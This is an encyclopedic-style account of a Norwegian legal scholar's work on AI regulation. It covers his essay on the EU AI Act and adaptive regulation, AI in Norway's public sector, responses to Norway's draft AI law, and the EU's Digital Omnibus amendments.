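In 2025 Esayas, Langford and four co-authors published a working paper on whether judgments get published at all. "Open Justice Data in Europe: A Patchwork" covers 12 national jurisdictions and two regional courts. They found that legal requirements and court practice vary enormously, and that the obstacles to publication include budgets and organisation as well as law. They saw some value in the variety, because countries can learn from each other's experiments, but thought it was time to move towards common standards.

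Langford spoke on licensing at an EU webinar in May 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Webinar open judicial data* (2025). The Council of Europe also proposed a workshop on the subject for that year's Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference. The proposal, in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 WS 377 Licensing Judicial Data Reuse Managing Human Rights Risks* (2025), described licensing as "underdeveloped or inconsistently applied" in many European countries and called for standardised models, much as the study had done a year before.

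## Views on how AI should be regulated

Esayas gave his most direct account of how to regulate AI in *The EU AI Act*, a short Berkman Klein Center essay from his year at Harvard. BI Norwegian Business School lists him as the essay's only author. He wrote it in 2023, just after the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act and before the final text was settled.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' trustworthiness. Systems for screening job applicants or deciding on welfare benefits count as high-risk, so they must pass an assessment and meet requirements on data quality and transparency. Chatbots and deepfakes carry limited risk, and the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no new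 duties.

### A law that can be revised

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended use. This left a gap for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on the bill, so Parliament could add duties for the companies that make such models. They would have to look for risks and reduce them before release, register the models in an EU database and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Esayas called the timing fortunate and asked how often lawmakers could count on it.

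He wanted "adaptive regulation" instead. He thought lawmakers should work more like software companies, which release products early and improve them as they learn how people use them. Lawmakers could test rules in pilot projects and write regular reviews into the law. They could also learn from other countries, which meant the EU should be less eager to dictate standards to the world. The bill already let the Commission add new uses to the risk categories, but given the Commission's record with such powers, he doubted this would be fast enough.

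The story about lucky timing is a little too simple. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, notes that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, warned about the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between member states, raised it that November, and by late 2022 the governments had agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems. Uuk helped shape these provisions and has a reason to stress the foresight behind them, but the dates support him. They also suggest a problem for adaptive regulation, because lawmakers knew about the gap early on but treated it as urgent only after ChatGPT, and a scheduled review might not have had the same effect.

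Esayas also thought Parliament had asked for too much. Its version required companies to manage risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights. He worried that this would produce a catch-all law and dilute its effect, because companies would struggle to turn such broad goals into concrete safeguards. A company that sells CV-screening software, for example, can test whether the software rejects more women than men, but would find it much harder to test its effect on the rule of law. He preferred to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, which he considered crucial for democracy, and to give researchers access to models, data and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

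That last proposal is more concrete, but he didn't discuss one of its risks. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so researchers would probably have to work under strict security.

Industry's main objection to the Act was its cost. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, had signed an open letter warning that it could drive companies and investors out of Europe. Esayas thought such trade-offs were inevitable. He noted that Google had delayed the EU release of its chatbot Bard by two months over data protection law, then launched it with better privacy safeguards. He conceded that adaptive regulation has costs, but argued, without giving figures, that static rules designed for hardware could cost even more. His claim is plausible for society as a whole, but a small company may still find it harder to follow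 a changing law than a big one with a legal department.

### The Act as adopted

Negotiators agreed on the final text in December 2023, and it contains much of what Esayas had asked for. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, inform the developers who build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the duties are lighter for most open-source models. The most capable models carry "systemic risk", meaning society-wide risks such as large cyberattacks. Their providers must also test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders.

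The details of these duties are in a code of practice, which the EU can update without amending the law. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it, according to Uuk. More than twenty companies have signed it, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act also requires an annual review of its lists of banned and high-risk uses, and at least one regulatory sandbox in each member state.

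Lawmakers kept democracy, the rule of law and the environment among the Act's stated aims, but the risk assessment for high-risk systems covers only health, safety and fundamental rights. This is close to the division Esayas wanted. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. Esayas had less success with access for outside researchers, who got no general right to examine a model, although the Commission can evaluate one and appoint independent experts to help.

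Esayas has since contributed two chapters to a 2024 commentary on the Act. One, written with Luca Tosoni, covers Article 81, which lets the Commission settle disputes when one country restricts an AI system and another objects. The same year he gave a lecture called "Systemic Risk and the Tiered Regulatory Framework". The title refers to the extra duties for the most capable models, but it doesn't show how serious he thinks the dangers are.

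### Norway's public sector

Esayas and Hauglid (2024) wrote about AI in government in a chapter on Norway for a Nordic Council of Ministers report on the digital public sector in seven countries. Mathias Hauglid is a lawyer who wrote his doctoral thesis on bias in medical AI. The chapter discusses the AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time.

Norwegian agencies already automate many decisions. By May 2022 the immigration directorate had fully automated almost half of its citizenship decisions, and some applicants who would once have waited months got an answer in seconds. In 2018 the state's student loan fund used machine learning to choose which students to ask for proof that they lived away from their parents. Of the 15,000 chosen this way, 11.6% failed the check, compared with 5.5% of 10,000 students chosen at random.

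The citizenship system checks applications against fixed requirements, while the loan fund's model learned from data. Legislators in Norway have mostly had the first kind of system in mind, which Esayas and Hauglid call "hard-coded" software. NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, may fully automate a decision only if the criteria leave no room for discretion or the answer is obvious. A program may therefore calculate a pension but not decide whether somebody had a good excuse for missing an appointment.

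Esayas and Hauglid think this focus is too narrow, because hard-coded software is the easiest kind to explain. They are more concerned about AI that advises an official, who may simply follow the advice. Norway had hardly any specific rules for this use of AI. The tax authority, for example, admitted that it didn't always know why its model ranked a taxpayer as high-risk. An official still makes the final decision there, so safeguards written for automated decisions may not apply.

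Another obstacle was the reuse of data. NAV wanted to predict which people on sick leave would be away for a long time, so that it could avoid unnecessary meetings. To train the model, it needed records of people who had been on sick leave in the past, but it put the project on hold because it wasn't clear that any law allowed it to use them this way. In health care, a 2021 amendment partly solves this problem by letting developers apply to use patients' data for systems that support clinical decisions.

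Protection of people's rights was also scattered. Drawing on the work of a Norwegian government commission on data protection, Esayas and Hauglid write that no agency was responsible for assessing everything the public sector does with personal data. (Esayas had criticised the law on companies' use of data for a similar gap.) By spring 2022 more than 16 laws and ministerial orders allowed automated decisions, but they included few provisions on how to protect the people affected.

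Their main warning is based on a Dutch example that they get partly wrong. They blame SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, for false accusations against more than 26,000 families, but those accusations came from a separate scandal over childcare benefits at the Dutch tax authority. A court did stop SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. Both cases show that governments can do serious harm with risk scores, but mixing them up makes it hard to assess the chapter's claim that the AI Act could have prevented "this scandal".

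Esayas and Hauglid also see a possible conflict between Norwegian law and the AI Act. Norway stops NAV from automating discretionary decisions partly because of the risk of discrimination. The Act treats systems for such decisions as high-risk, but allows companies to sell systems that meet its requirements. They ask whether the Norwegian limit is still justified once the Act addresses the same risk.

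There is a good case that it is. The Act allows a company to sell a system, but it doesn't oblige NAV to use one. Esayas and Hauglid themselves point out that most of the duties in the proposal fell on the companies that provide such systems, and few on the agencies that use them. They also note that rules on data quality can't fix a decision to use a system only in poor neighbourhoods. A national limit on what NAV may automate covers some of these gaps.

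They recommended that Norway make rules for AI that supports decisions and create a clear legal basis for training models on public data. They supported a body like Denmark's Data Ethics Council to coordinate the many separate laws and check their effect on people's rights. They also proposed that the Nordic and Baltic countries share what they learn from sandboxes and build a common database of unexpected errors and biases.

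Another recommendation was to revise Norway's Pilot Scheme Act of 1993, which lets public agencies depart from existing rules for up to four years to try something new. The act is an example of the adaptive regulation Esayas had called for in his essay, but agencies have made little use of it. A 2021 evaluation found 143 public-sector experiments, of which only 45 had used the act, just two of them after 2008. Another 55 had no legal basis. The act also forbids experiments that weaken confidentiality or individual rights, which rules out many AI projects. A law that permits experiments is therefore not enough if agencies don't know about it or can't use it for what they want to try.

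Norway's sandbox for responsible AI, run by the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, has done better. It had worked with more than ten projects and published reports on what they learned. But a sandbox can only help an agency understand the law, so it couldn't provide the legal basis that NAV lacked.

Esayas (2024) updated this account for the final AI Act in his June slides, *Regulering av KI i offentlig sektor*. Norway already had the GDPR, the European Convention on Human Rights, its constitution and its laws on discrimination and public administration. The AI Act would add rules on data quality, permission to use sensitive data to test high-risk systems for discrimination, and some scope to reuse data inside a sandbox. He also thought the Act would give legitimacy to advanced decision systems.

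Esayas thought Norway still needed rules for areas the Act leaves out or treats lightly. He named military AI first. He also listed the Act's exceptions for police, migration and border control, which affect the registration of high-risk systems, transparency and people's consent to real-world tests. He wanted Norway to take a leading role in these areas. He said public agencies had no reason to worry if they already had effective systems for following existing law.

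### Norway's draft AI law

Norway is not in the EU, but as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA) it adopts most EU single-market rules. In 2025 its digitalisation ministry held a consultation on a law to implement the AI Act. Six legal researchers replied on 30 September in the University of Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025): Lars Arnesen, Øystein Flø Baste, Esayas, Live Sunniva Hjort, Malcolm Langford and Tobias Mahler. Esayas signed as an associate professor at the NRCCL, so he had returned there by then.

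The six first asked the ministry to explain how far Norway could go beyond the Act. They argued that Norway may still restrict the use of AI in particular sectors or give people more rights, as Italy had done in areas the Act doesn't fully harmonise. This defends national rules more firmly than the 2024 chapter did, but the two are compatible, since a country can have the power to keep a limit and still ask whether the limit is needed.

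Their longest objection concerned the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The ministry believed that the new law would be enough for Norway to meet the convention's requirements. The six disagreed, because the Act mostly puts duties on companies and agencies and gives few rights to the people affected. Under Article 86, people can demand an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but this generally doesn't cover AI in medical devices. The convention requires that people get enough information to challenge decisions that significantly affect their human rights. A patient who never learns that AI in a medical device influenced a decision about treatment might not know there is a reason to use their right to complain.

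On policing, the ministry had said that justice and home affairs fall outside the EEA agreement. The six wanted a closer analysis, partly because "law enforcement" is a vague term and some ordinary agencies may think their work qualifies. They agreed that Norwegian law already prevents the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places or predicting who will commit crimes, because no statute authorises either. They still recommended writing the Act's bans into Norwegian law for clarity. They also cited a Council of Europe recommendation for states to keep a register of all public-sector AI systems, partly to identify their cumulative effects.

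They saw no obvious problem with making Nkom, the communications authority, the coordinating supervisor, but suggested involving specialist bodies in areas such as education and employment. They also criticised the draft for calling an organisation that uses an AI system an *idriftsetter*, roughly "one who puts into operation", because the term suggests a one-off installation in Norwegian IT contracts.

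Their point about learning matters most for Esayas's larger argument. Courts may take years to clarify what the Act means, and much of what companies and assessors learn when they certify high-risk systems will not be public. Regular review works badly if that evidence stays private. The six asked the ministry to find a way to resolve the main uncertainties but didn't propose one. It is unclear how far the bill has progressed since the consultation.

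### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed two sets of amendments to the EU's digital laws, known together as the Digital Omnibus. One deals with the AI Act and the other mainly with data, privacy and cybersecurity. The second would also move the rules of the Open Data Directive, which Esayas had applied to court judgments, into the Data Act. The aim, according to the Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), was to achieve the same objectives at a lower compliance cost.

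The most important proposal for AI was to delay the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the rules would start once technical standards and other support were available, with a delay of at most 16 months. The Jacques Delors Centre noted in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* that lawmakers had to adopt the change before the August deadline to delay the rules. Negotiations were still under way in March 2026, with a vote in Parliament expected in June.

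Esayas had called for a law that could change, and the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act about eighteen months after its adoption. But he wanted revisions to be based on experiments and systematic review. The Omnibus proposed new dates for the high-risk rules before anyone had to follow them, so there was little experience to draw on. A delay is still sensible if companies would otherwise have to comply without the standards that explain how.

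Changing the rules does create uncertainty, though. A company building a recruitment tool in early 2026 had to prepare for an August deadline that might disappear. The essay answers the worry about cost but doesn't specifically address this one. Fixed review dates would help, because companies would at least know when the rules might change.

A stronger objection is that each revision gives opponents of a rule another chance to weaken it. Arnesen, Schwemer and Weitzenboeck (2026), in *Den digitale omnibus-pakken*, describe strong business interests and civil society groups trying to influence EU digital law. The Commission did no full impact assessment of the Omnibus, saying the changes were technical. Arnesen and his co-authors argue that the changes clearly go further. One would shift much of the responsibility for ensuring that staff understand AI from companies to governments and the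 Commission. Another would reduce the registration burden for companies that have themselves decided that a system in a high-risk area isn't high-risk.

Esayas doesn't address this objection in his essay either, but his other work suggests part of a reply. He and Hauglid wanted a body to check how every change in the law affects people's fundamental rights, and the Omnibus would have been a good case for such a check.

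Some of the amendments address problems that Esayas and Hauglid had described. The two scholars had pointed out that the AI Act allowed the use of sensitive data to detect bias only in high-risk systems. The Omnibus would extend this to other AI systems and models. It would also clarify that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop AI with personal data. This clarification would probably not have saved NAV's project, because the GDPR doesn't let public authorities use this legal basis for their official tasks.

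In 2026 Esayas co-wrote *The Oslo Submission on the Digital Omnibus and the Digital Fitness Check* with Sebastian Schwemer, Emily Weitzenboeck, Live Sunniva Hjort, Malcolm Langford, Rebecca Schmidt, Tobias Mahler, Beata Paragi, Malgorzata Cyndecka and Riccardo Lazzardi. Schwemer and Weitzenboeck also wrote the critical article on the Omnibus with a third author, but Esayas did not work on it and may not share all its views.

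The Digital Fitness Check is a wider review of how the EU's digital laws work together and jointly affect people, businesses and public authorities. It is closer to the systematic review that Esayas recommended in 2023, but the Commission opened it on the same day it proposed the Omnibus. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe objected to this timing in its *Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026), and to the implication that an accumulation of rules protecting people's rights must be bad for business. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026 with just under 200 submissions, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. The Commission plans to adopt the results in early 2027.
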